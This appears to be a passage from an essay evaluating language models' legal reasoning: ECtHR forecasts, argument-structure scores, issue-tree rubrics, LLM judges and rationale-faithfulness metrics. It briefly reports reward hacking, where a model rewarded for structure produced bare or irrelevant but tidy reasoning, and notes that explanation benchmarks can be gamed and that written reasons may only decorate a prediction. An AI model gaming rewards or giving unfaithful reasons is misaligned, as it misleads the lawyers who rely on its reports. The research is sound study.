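A completed rebuttal field lists the exceptions that the model generated itself or that the prompt suggested. OBJECTION's lawyer, for instance, looks for self-defence and insanity partly because its instructions name them. An empty field is harder to interpret, because the law may have no relevant exception, the model may lack information about one, or it may not have searched for one.

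A lawyer can reduce this uncertainty by starting from a list that the model did not write, such as the defences in the relevant statute or a practitioner's textbook. For each defence, the model could list the facts in the file that support it and those that count against it, and identify who has to prove it. For self-defence, it might list the fact that the man was still struggling in support, and the fact that the knife was out of reach against. This is much more useful than "except in self-defence", because the lawyer can check both facts against the file.

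A complete list of exceptions would not cover every way an argument can fail. In Jeong and Lee's Korean data, 1,464 of the 2,121 acquittals came at the offence stage, often because the prosecution had not proved its case. Their keyword search partly determined that proportion, so it is weak evidence about Korean courts in general. A defendant does not need an exception if the prosecution fails to prove that he took the money. The weakness is then in the argument's grounds, and a lawyer who reads only the rebuttal field will miss it.

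## Whether a complete argument is a good one, or a correct prediction

An argument can have all its parts, with none of them empty or trivial, and still be shallow or lead to a wrong prediction. Raina and colleagues measured how often this happens in GPT-5.4's answers on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

The Court decides these cases by asking, in a fixed order, whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served a legitimate aim such as public safety, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". To answer the last question, the Court carries out a proportionality analysis, weighing the restriction against its purpose. The study tests completeness against these steps, which differ from the parts of Toulmin's layout.

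### Four steps, with or without instructions

Raina and colleagues collected 30 judgments published from April 2025 onwards and tried three prompts. The plain prompt did not mention the four steps. The expert prompt set out the steps as a legal scholar had written them. For the guide prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote its own list of steps from the Court's official guide to the right, then applied them.

Three senior law students compared the answers with the Court's reasoning. They recorded whether each step was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They also rated how concise the whole answer was. Their ratings cover 22 of the 30 cases.

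| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Conciseness (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 3.95 | 3.87 | 0.82 (18 of 22) |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 4.38 | 0.77 (17 of 22) |
| Guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.10 | 0.77 (17 of 22) |
| Always "violation" | – | – | – | 0.77 (17 of 22) |

GPT-5.4 covered nearly every step without being told to, presumably because the test is standard and appears throughout its training data. The expert prompt raised the rating for comprehensiveness by half a point, even though its answers were shorter, averaging 963 tokens against 1,341 for the plain prompt, so the students were not simply rewarding length. More hidden reasoning did not lead to better ratings. The guide prompt used the most, about 3,550 tokens per case against 2,000 for the expert prompt, partly because it ran at a higher reasoning setting.

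The forecasts did not improve. Across 60 rated answers, comprehensiveness and correctness had a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Answers with the right forecast averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness and those with the wrong one averaged 4.20, so less comprehensive reasoning was not a useful sign of a wrong forecast in this sample.

The sample is too small to settle the question. Each prompt produced only four or five wrong forecasts, and most ratings were 4 or 5, so there was little variation to correlate. With 60 answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3 when the measured one is 0.08, and the real range is wider because the same cases recur. The study is good evidence against a strong relation but only weak evidence against a modest one. It also covers only one model and one article of the Convention.

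The expert prompt also appears to contain a mistake. As printed, its last step reverses the outcomes, telling the model to predict a violation if the interference *can* be defended as necessary and no violation if it cannot. GPT-5.4 seems not to have followed this instruction, at least in the published example, where it classified the interference as unnecessary and predicted a violation. Even so, the apparent mistake is another reason not to draw conclusions from the one-case difference in accuracy.

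### The prisoner's printouts

In that example, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a Turkish prison withheld 61 pages of internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had mailed to him. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises for an injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management. Under all three prompts, GPT-5.4 predicted a violation, mainly because the prison had refused the pages without assessing their content.

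The Court found no violation. It accepted that checking large volumes of printouts for hidden messages would overwhelm prison staff and noted that prisoners could obtain publications in other ways.

GPT-5.4's grounds were accurate, but its warrant, that a prison must assess each item individually, was too broad. The Court allows general rules where individual checks are impractical. In its answer to the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 cited *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* in support of individual assessment, whereas the Court cited the same judgment for the practical advantages of a general rule.

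Raina and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the Court's tacit understanding of what makes a prison workable. They may be right, but part of that understanding was in the file. Paragraph 23 quotes the Turkish Constitutional Court's view that inspecting photocopies individually would place an unreasonable burden on prisons. None of GPT-5.4's three answers cites paragraph 23, although each cites more than a dozen other paragraphs.

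This fits a pattern of over-citation across the sample. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, compared with the Court's 13 or so. All the paragraphs the model cited existed, and they included over 80% of those that the Court had relied on and the model had seen. A lawyer can trust such references to be real, but there are too many for her to tell from them which facts matter.

The answer to the expert prompt was also vague on lawfulness. It stated that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful, which would have ended the case in the prisoner's favour, but then moved to the next step as if the point were open. The Court was firm that the interference had a legal basis, because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4 did not have the parties' submissions, so it had almost no way to detect this, but it could still have given a definite answer.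 Raina and colleagues also found vague conclusions and shallow proportionality analysis in other cases.

### Scoring the shape of an argument

A much larger study, *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026), seems to contradict all this. It scored the structure of models' reasoning and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. The method is unrelated to courts but uses Toulmin's parts of an argument.

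A small classifier reads the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and labels each sentence. It has eight labels, and a sentence can get several or none. Six of the labels are Toulmin's parts. The other two come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking: "monitoring", as in "Wait, I need to be more careful", and "evaluation", which covers judgments that a step is right or wrong. A formula then combines two measures:

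TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V is the average validity of the sentences. Kim and Yang list the permitted labels and pairs of labels, and a sentence's validity is its largest overlap with any entry on the list. A plain claim scores 1. A claim with a qualifier scores 0.5 because only one of its two labels is permitted. A sentence that is only a qualifier or only a rebuttal scores 0.

C measures how well the sentences follow one another:

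C = ½ × ((G − B) / T + 1)

G is the number of good transitions, such as a warrant followed by a claim. B is the number of bad transitions, such as one qualifier followed by another, and T is the total number of transitions.

These rules suit mathematics better than law, because they lower an argument's score for the parts that allow for exceptions. If each part of the six-part answer about the pedestrian and the driver counts as one sentence with one label, the answer's validity is 4/6, or 0.67. Removing "presumably" and the list of exceptions would raise it to 1, but a lawyer would then have no prompt to look for the driver's speed. In one of Kim and Yang's own examples, a model diagnosing a psychiatric patient correctly ruled out an alternative because the patient had suffered no sudden stress, but that sentence scored 0 because the classifier labelled it a rebuttal.

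The classifier itself makes many mistakes. Against human labels it had an average F1 of 0.67, and its worst result, 0.55, was for warrants.

### How correlations of 0.08 and 0.74 can both hold

Kim and Yang correlated averages rather than individual answers. They ran seven models on 39 benchmarks, took up to 100 answers from each of the 273 combinations, and compared each combination's average TRACE score with its share of correct answers. A high correlation means that models reason in a tidier way on the tests where they do well.

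Suppose a model gets 95% right on an easy test with little hesitation, so its reasoning averages 0.70 for structure. On a hard test, it gets 40% right and averages 0.50. Structure and accuracy rise together across the two tests, but within each test, right and wrong answers could have exactly the same structure scores. The score would then be useless for deciding which answers to trust. A lawyer usually has only one forecast, so she needs a relation that holds between individual answers. Raina and colleagues looked for one, using one model and one type of case, and found almost no relation between structure and accuracy at that level.

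For individual answers, Kim and Yang report only that correct ones scored higher on average than incorrect ones. The gap was 0.071 in the natural sciences and 0.038 in business, economics and law, the smallest of six fields. On both of their law tests, GPT-OSS-20B had a higher TRACE score than DeepSeek-R1, although it answered only 39% and 32% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% and 71% for DeepSeek-R1.

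The 0.74 is probably also a little inflated, because Kim and Yang tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the ones that correlated best with accuracy.

Their training experiment shows more about how useful structure is. They used the TRACE score as a reward for a small model. With no other reward, the model cut its reasoning down to a bare claim with minimal evidence. When they also rewarded length, it wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Adding a reward for correct answers fixed this, and the model then solved 84.7% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 77.9% after the same training without the structure score. Rewarding structure can apparently help a model when the content is checked separately.

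### Scoring the issues instead

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2026) check the content of legal reasoning using LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. They had a language model turn each judgment into a tree of issues, with smaller issues under the larger ones they help to decide. Each issue records what the parties argued and what the court concluded. The team corrected the trees for the 300 test cases by hand.

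An answer can earn up to 10 points, including five for predicting the court's order. If the case has N issues below the order, the answer earns 2/N points for each one it raises and another 3/N for deciding that issue as the court did.

In one case, an insolvent company owed a builder 78 million won and made a deal with its landlord that left less money for its creditors. The court cancelled the deal but did not make the landlord pay the builder. Gemini 2.5 Flash and EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, both wrongly predicted that the landlord would have to pay. An accuracy test would score the two answers the same, although Gemini found all three legal conditions for cancelling such a deal and EXAONE found only one. Gemini also raised six of the seven issues, decided four correctly and scored 3.43 points, and a lawyer could have used much of its analysis.

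GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models tested, with an average of 5.71. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would surely do better.

A model's accuracy on the main issue was closely related to how it handled the sub-issues. When GPT-4.1 correctly decided all the sub-issues it raised, it was right about the main issue 92% of the time. When it raised none of them, it was right 58% of the time. When it raised at least one and decided it wrongly, the figure fell to 34%. Some of this follows from the design, since a court's conclusions on the sub-issues largely determine the main issue, and difficult cases probably produce more mistakes at both levels. But it suggests that a rebuttal the model has raised and wrongly dismissed is a worse sign than an empty rebuttal field.

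This also explains why Lee and colleagues find a strong link between reasoning and outcome, while Raina and colleagues find none. LEGIT measures whether the model agreed with the court on each point, whereas the students rated how thoroughly the model dealt with each point. A lawyer with a pending case can judge only thoroughness, because the court has not yet decided the issues.

Training on the LEGIT score raised a small Gemma model's points for the final order from 1.82 to 2.61 out of 5, but lowered its points for raising issues from 1.19 to 1.07 out of 2. Lee and colleagues think it learned to avoid the subtler issues, where it risked being wrong. Those are often the issues a lawyer most needs to hear about. Giving the untrained model the authorities the court had cited raised its points for issues to 1.45, with a much smaller gain on the final order.

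### Can a language model grade the reasons?

Hiring lawyers to read thousands of answers is expensive, so most researchers use LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same grading task as the students. The LLM judges ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students did.

The LLM judges' ratings of individual answers matched the students' ratings poorly. Krippendorff's α measures agreement between graders, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For comprehensiveness, α was 0.41 among the LLM judges and only 0.09 among the students. Each LLM judge's ratings correlated with the students' average at a ρ between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are consistent with one another but cannot replace human graders.

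The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The students' α is low partly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, and their ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time. Their average is still noisy, though. A rough calculation from an α of 0.09 suggests that even a perfect grader would correlate only about 0.5 with the average of three such students, so GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not so bad. On this scale, neither the students nor the LLM judges could reliably tell one answer from another.

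Narrower questions produce more consistent scores. Lee and colleagues asked lawyers and LLM judges, one issue at a time, whether an answer raised the issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion. Two groups of Korean lawyers agreed on the scores at α = 0.87, and the GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. Some small open models agreed with the lawyers far less, one at only 0.11. When the same LLM judges instead saw the full judgment and gave each answer a single grade from 0 to 10, they agreed with one another much less. Between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, α fell from 0.82 to 0.26.

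Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because half the LEGIT score depends on whether the final order matched, which is easy to grade. On single issues, agreement between the two groups of lawyers had an F1 of 71 out of 100, and agreement between Gemini 2.0 Flash and the lawyers had an F1 of 62. The LLM judges were also more lenient than the lawyers, often giving credit for a legal concept that resembled the right one.

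### Giving the model the law as well as the steps

If GPT-5.4 already follows the Court's test unprompted, the law that goes into each step may matter more than the steps. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested this on 13 freedom-of-assembly cases from the European court in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*. They asked whether legal doctrine constrains a model's decisions, since legal realists hold that judges often decide first and add the doctrine afterwards. To avoid hindsight, they took the facts from summaries written before the decisions.

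Seven models, counting GPT-5 at two reasoning settings as two, forecast each case under six conditions. The table gives averages across the models.

| Material supplied with the facts | Correct outcomes | Score for reasons (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.64 |
| Outline of the Court's four-stage test | 75% | 0.64 |
| Relevant passages from the Court's guide | 80% | 0.68 |
| A map linking legal tests, questions and precedents | 87% | 0.71 |
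| Passages and map, side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, merged into a plan for the case | 96% | 0.78 |

The outline alone made no real difference to either measure, whereas supplying the law improved both. Likewise, a prompt that only lists Toulmin's six headings will probably not make predictions more accurate, because the model also needs something reliable to put under "warrant" and "backing".

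However, the study used 13 cases, so each case accounts for almost eight percentage points. Its 4,914 observations come from running and grading those cases many times. The results tables also lack a figure for always answering "violation", so it is hard to say how good 73% is.

Some models may also have memorised the decisions, since only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have knowledge cut-offs earlier than all 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every case right from the facts alone, which may reflect memory rather than skill. Engel and colleagues reply that a model that remembered the decisions would do equally well under every condition. This is mostly convincing, though a retrieved passage could also help a model recall a case it had seen.

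The results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that could not have memorised the cases, differ from the average. With the passages alone, both models got all 13 cases right, up from 77% for GPT-4o and 64% for DeepSeek-R1. With the merged plan, GPT-4o did no better than with the passages alone, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse, at 85%. GPT-5, which may have seen the decisions, wrote that plan for every model. The passages came from a 2025 edition of the Court's guide, which may discuss some of the 13 cases. If those paragraphs were not removed, the retrieved text would have included the answers to those cases.

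The scores for reasons should also be treated with caution. LLM judges supply 85% of each score by grading answers from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, and they are least reliable on broad scales like this. The biggest gains were in using precedent and citing sources, which is unsurprising because the model has the Court's guide to cite from.

Engel and colleagues also tested whether better reasons went with correct outcomes, and found a weak relation. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 60% figure is probably too high, because it relies on a composite score that, as printed, gives answers written without retrieval only three-quarters of the marks they would get under the study's own formula, and those answers were also less accurate. Among answers written with the retrieved passages,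 the relation disappeared or slightly reversed. Lawyers' research tools usually retrieve law in a similar way, so how well their answers are argued may be an especially poor guide to whether their forecasts are right.

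## Testing whether highlighted passages drove a prediction

Some systems explain a prediction by highlighting the passages of the case that supposedly drove it, without writing an argument. These passages correspond to Toulmin's grounds, but no warrant or backing connects them to the claim. Because the passages are part of the input, anyone who can run the system can measure their influence directly by deleting them and checking whether the prediction changes. Written reasons need other tests because they are not part of the input.

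### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two usual measures. Let p(text) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it reads only that text. Then:

sufficiency = p(full case) − p(passages only)

comprehensiveness = p(full case) − p(case without passages)

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 that the dismissal in the warehouse file will stand, and highlights the two written warnings and the hearing. With only those passages as input, the probability is 0.80, and with everything else, it is 0.70 (all numbers are invented). Sufficiency is the drop from 0.90 to 0.80, or 0.10, and a low score is good because it means the passages alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop from 0.90 to 0.70, or 0.20. Here a higher score is better, since it means the prediction weakens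 without the passages. A negative comprehensiveness score would mean that the probability rose when the passages meant to explain it were removed.

Later work often reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, and compares both scores with a blank text, since a model may lean towards one outcome before it reads anything. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, use this version:

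S(text) = 1 − max(0, p(full case) − p(text))

normalised sufficiency = (S(passages only) − S(blank)) / (1 − S(blank))

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full case) − p(case without passages)) / (1 − S(blank))

If the warehouse classifier gives 0.50 for a blank text, then S(passages only) is 0.90 and S(blank) is 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.50. The full file raises the classifier's confidence by 0.40 over the blank text. The passages alone preserve three quarters of that gain, and deleting them removes half of it.

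### High scores, unusable passages

Namazov and colleagues tested whether passages that score well on these measures make sense to a lawyer. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model built for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The model had an F1 score of 0.77 on data with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. It is a classifier that returns a probability and cannot write reasons, so the results do not carry over directly to a model like GPT-5.4.

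They then extracted passages in two ways. MaRC searches for a small part of the text, made up of connected stretches, that preserves the prediction when everything else is masked and weakens it when removed. ISR tries seven ways of scoring the importance of words, at various passage lengths, and keeps the combination that produces the passage whose removal changes the prediction most.

| Passages | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
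|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

MaRC's scores look strong, but it searches for passages with these two properties, which explains some of its lead. Deleting random passages already produced a comprehensiveness of 0.45, and ISR barely beat the random baseline on sufficiency.

Two legal experts then worked on ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A knew which article the Court had found to be violated, read the facts, and marked the passages that supported that finding. Expert B read only the passages selected by Expert A, MaRC and ISR. For each set, Expert B decided whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine.

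Many of the passages were barely readable. ISR's 25 fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a disputed flat in Moscow and an eviction, include "sold the", "for the flat" and "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". Expert B called them "just random words". MaRC's passages tend to be longer but can break off before the key information. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, where a father was trying to have his children returned to Spain, one passage about the constitutional court's ruling ends with the words "cancelled the previous decisions on the grounds that", omitting the grounds.

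Expert A's passages from the same case form a story in which the family lived in Spain, the mother took the children to Hungary and announced that she would stay, the father applied for their return, and a court ordered it. Across the ten cases, Expert A marked 91 passages, compared with 108 from ISR and 168 from MaRC. Expert A's passages were whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. They totaled 3,959 tokens against MaRC's 5,183, so MaRC's passages did not fail because they contained too little text overall.

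The study was small, with ten cases and one assessor, and the Court had found a violation in all ten, so it gives no information about passages that support a finding of no violation. It still shows that a high faithfulness score does not guarantee a usable explanation. An earlier round on five other cases supports the same conclusion. Several experts voted on each passage separately in that round, and judged that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

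Language models were poor substitutes for Expert B. The best of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Expert B about sufficiency at κ = 0.40 (κ has the same scale as α). Because there were only 30 sets of passages to grade, the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71.

### Why the measures disagree

In Namazov and colleagues' tests, which method is better depends on the measure. They also tested how well the classifier predicted when it saw only the passages. MaRC's passages gave an F1 of 0.58, not far above the 0.51 for random ones. Passages chosen by the classifier's attention weights (internal numbers that set how much each token contributes) gave 0.73, although their normalised sufficiency was only 0.26. The two measures can differ because F1 is based on the correct answers, while sufficiency is based on the classifier's confidence in its original prediction, right or wrong.

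Highlighting more text makes it easier to preserve a prediction. To control for this, Namazov and colleagues deleted the same share of tokens for every method and retrained the classifier on what was left. ISR did better than MaRC on this test, and attention weights did best.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are not just measurement error. Highlighting a passage can mean that the prediction depends on it or that it is enough for the prediction, and the highlighting doesn't show which. Suppose the warehouse file describes the warnings both in letters and in the minutes of the hearing, and the classifier highlights only the letters. The letters may be enough to support its prediction, but deleting them doesn't change the prediction because the minutes remain. The explanation is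 then accurate only if highlighting means that a passage is enough for the prediction.

Two sets of passages can even swap places. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model that considers four features and, in probability terms, is certain of its prediction when it has all of them:

| Highlighted features | Probability with only these | Probability without these |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
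| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Features 2 and 3 are the better explanation by sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 by comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues would choose the measure according to the explanation's purpose. They discuss the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, which list the main reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded an omitted factor wrongly, the applicant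 would have no reason to check it.

A lawyer may want to know whether a forecast would stay the same if the employer lost the warning letters. Her question is about how much the forecast depends on the letters, so comprehensiveness is the closer of the two measures to what she needs, though neither shows whether the court would care about the letters.

The way researchers remove text also affects the result. A case with words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested this on seven language models, using general tasks such as classifying film reviews but no legal cases. It compared the highlighted words with random selections of the same size. For one Llama model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the highlighted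 words beat the random ones 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the other words. When they instead replaced the other words with words from unrelated examples, the highlighted words won 42.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. A gap that large was exceptional, but the choice of method changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 comparisons.

Developers can also raise the scores without improving the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that exploits how the measures work. On one dataset, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen passages from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2 out of 100.

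Good legal passages might not score well. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that passages chosen by people do not necessarily have high sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human choices. Namazov and colleagues report neither score for Expert A's passages. If the classifier kept its predictions when given only those passages, that would be some evidence that it can use the facts a lawyer would use.

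### Does removing bias change the explanations?

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested the connection between a classifier's fairness and the faithfulness of its explanations on 11,000 cases from the European court. The Stereotype Content Model (SCM) is a theory from psychology that people stereotype groups by how warm and how competent they seem. While training a LegalBERT classifier, El Kacemi and colleagues added a penalty that pushed apart its internal representations of words at opposite ends of those two scales.

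The penalty did not make the classifier fairer. Unfairness here is the gap between groups in how often the classifier predicted a violation. The gap went from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity, both within the normal variation between training runs. Accuracy hardly changed either. But the explanations became less faithful on one measure, sufficiency, which this study scores in the original direction (higher is worse). When the classifier saw only the 5% of tokens that the explanation ranked highest, its probabilities moved by 0.170 on average, up from 0.128. Sufficiency got worse in all five training runs, while comprehensiveness barely changed.

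When El Kacemi and colleagues paired the same words at random, sufficiency worsened by about the same amount, so stereotypes apparently did not cause the decline. Any penalty of this kind seems to disturb the explanations.

The study supports only the narrow warning that a change in explanation scores is not evidence of a change in fairness. Debiasing didn't work here, so the study can't show what happens to explanations when it does. The fairness figures are also rough, because El Kacemi and colleagues inferred the groups from keywords in the judgments, and for gender this put 931 of the 1,000 test cases in one group and 69 in the other.

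### Faithful to a reason no lawyer would accept

A classifier can learn a bad rule from bad labels, and a faithful explanation will then show that bad rule. Namazov and colleagues found bad labels in a dataset of European court cases that Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2019. The dataset lists 5,263 cases as non-violations, but only 1,143 of them are cases where the Court found no violation. In most of the others, the Court rejected the complaint as inadmissible, for example because it came too late, without deciding whether there was a violation. In about 300, the Court had found a violation, but the summary of its conclusion did not use the expected keywords. A 2021 dataset has far fewer errors, about 40 in 1,045.

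*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that a classifier trained on the 2019 data relies on differences that have no legal bearing on whether there was a violation. In almost all the inadmissible cases, the facts open with a set sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other cases that information comes in an earlier section, which the dataset leaves out, so the paragraph numbers in the facts also start higher. Removing the paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered the classifier's F1 from about 81 to 51 out of 100. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case was enough to flip the prediction.

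A perfectly faithful explanation of that classifier would highlight the paragraph numbers and the word "represented". It would be useless as a legal argument, and a better extraction method could not improve it, because the fault is in the classifier. But a lawyer who saw it would know not to rely on the prediction, whereas more plausible passages would hide the problem from her.

Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers and trained the classifier to ignore the country, the length of the text and a list of words that an expert had marked as irrelevant. Its F1 stayed at about 81. The overlap between the paragraphs it relied on most and those an expert had chosen rose from 29.7% to 34.5%, compared with 28.2% for random selection. Because this comparison used whole paragraphs, broken fragments cannot explain why the overlap remained so low.

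Namazov and colleagues left inadmissible cases out of their dataset, which should remove the main reason paragraph numbers would predict the outcome. Yet 14 of ISR's 25 fragments from *Malayevy* contain a paragraph number. The classifier may still be using the numbers, perhaps as a clue to the length of the text, or ISR may tend to select them whether or not the classifier uses them. Deleting the numbers from the test cases, as Santosh and colleagues did, would help show which explanation is right.

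## Testing whether written reasons drove a prediction

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons drove its prediction in four ways. They can edit a decisive fact, alter the reasons and let the model finish its answer, add an irrelevant cue and see whether the reasons mention its influence, or check whether the reasons help someone predict the model's answers on changed cases.

The warehouse dismissal can serve as an example for all four. Suppose the model predicts a win for the employer and gives this argument (the statute is invented):

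- **Grounds:** The worker received two written warnings and a hearing.
- **Warrant:** A dismissal after two written warnings and a hearing is generally fair.
- **Backing:** Section 9 of the Employment Act.
- **Qualifier:** Presumably.
- **Rebuttal:** The employer refused an internal appeal.
- **Claim:** The dismissal stands.

Every test needs several runs of the original case for comparison. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If the prediction changes in one out of five runs of the unedited case, a single change after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

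### Editing a decisive fact

To test the grounds, a researcher replaces the two written warnings in the file with one informal conversation and reruns the case. The model should now predict a win for the worker and mention the conversation. If it still predicts a win for the employer and gives a new reason, the prediction did not depend on the warnings, even if the first argument listed them as grounds.

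*PROSE* (2026), which has a language model rewrite guilty cases as innocent ones, sets useful rules for making the edit cleanly. The rewrite may change only one element of the offence, must keep the other material facts, and must replace any sentence that contradicts the new fact. If the defendant committed the crime several times, the edit must cover every act that could support the charge. In the warehouse file, the researcher would also have to remove the warnings from the minutes of the hearing.

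A model that changes its answer after any edit would do well on this test, so researchers also need edits that should make no difference. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a set of 8,000 criminal cases with both types of edit. Some edits change a legally material point, such as intent, the amount stolen or self-defence. Others change only the wording, the defendant's ethnicity or the level of the court. Chen and colleagues found that existing legal models often reacted to the irrelevant changes and confused related statutes.

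A model that passes both parts responds to the right facts, which is valuable, but a classifier that gives no reasons could also pass.

### Juris Policy Optimization

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious use of the fact-editing test. Its method, Juris Policy Optimization, trains small open models to predict judgments in Chinese criminal cases. The model writes its answer in four steps, extracting the facts, analysing the statutes, determining the charge and predicting the sentence. In Toulmin's terms, the facts are the grounds, the statutory analysis contains the warrant and backing, and the charge and sentence are two claims. The format has no separate place for a qualifier or rebuttal.

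Training has two stages. First, a larger "teacher" model sees each case together with the court's decision and writes four steps leading to that decision. The small model learns to imitate about 240,000 of these answers. In the second stage, the small model writes its own answers to about 9,700 cases, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward:

reward = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

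The accuracy reward compares the articles, charge and sentence with the court's and checks the output format. The structure reward is a sum over the four steps:

structure = Σ wₖ · I(Gₖ) · min(log(1 + η·ℓₖ), 1)

Here wₖ is the weight of step k, and I(Gₖ) is 1 if the step appears and 0 if it doesn't. ℓₖ is the step's length divided by a target minimum, and η controls how quickly the reward rises with length. The cap of 1 means padding adds no reward beyond a certain point. The formula rewards steps for being present and long enough, so an irrelevant paragraph under "statutory analysis" would receive as much as a careful reading of the statute.

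The consistency reward averages three scores. A simple statistical model estimates how likely the cited articles are given the words in the facts, a table records which charges belong to which articles, and past cases show whether the sentence is typical for the charge. Kang and colleagues calculate all three from the articles, charge and sentence in the final answer, so the reward, as described, does not depend on what is written in the four steps. They acknowledge that their rewards do not capture why particular facts satisfy a statute.

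The method still improved both the predictions and the arguments. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the F1 score for articles rose from 0.62 to 0.89 after the first stage and 0.94 after the second. Three legal experts, who did not know which system had written what, graded each step in 800 cases as satisfactory or not. They accepted 51% of the base model's statutory analyses, 66% after the first stage and 81% after the second.

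The separate steps also make some errors easier to find. In one published output, a man pushes his neighbour in a dispute over drainage pipes and breaks the neighbour's leg. The fourth step reduces the sentence because the man surrendered, but no surrender appears in the printed facts or the model's first step. The output received full marks for the article and the charge.

To test whether the steps drive the predictions, legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug. Kang and colleagues then counted how often the predicted article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires.

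| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Outputs that changed as the law requires |
|---|---|
| Base model | 43% |
| After imitating the teacher | 61% |
| Full method | 83% |
| Full method, with teacher's reasons written answer-first | 60% |

The teacher wrote the reasons for the last row without having to work forward from the facts, and it tended to start from the known answer and justify it. With 500 cases, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the large differences.

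Kang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the written steps "drive the prediction rather than decorate it". The experiment doesn't establish this, because it changed the facts and measured the outputs without altering the steps in between. A model could get the charge directly from the injury grade in the file and then write four steps to match. Editing the grade would change both the charge and the steps, so the model would score 100% even though its steps had no effect on the charge.

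The comparison between teachers is more persuasive. The cases and correct answers were the same and only the reasons differed, yet the full method with answer-first reasons did no better than imitation alone with forward reasons. The reasons a model is trained on apparently affect which facts it responds to later. But training may have built this response into the model's weights, so the steps it writes for a new case could still have no effect on its prediction.

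Part of the improvement probably also comes from higher general accuracy, since the full method does better on unedited cases too. The experiment included no irrelevant edits, so it cannot show how often the trained model changes its answer in response to an edit that shouldn't matter.

A more direct experiment would keep the case file unchanged, replace "minor injury" with "serious injury" in the model's first written step, and have the model write the other three steps.

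### Rewriting the warrant

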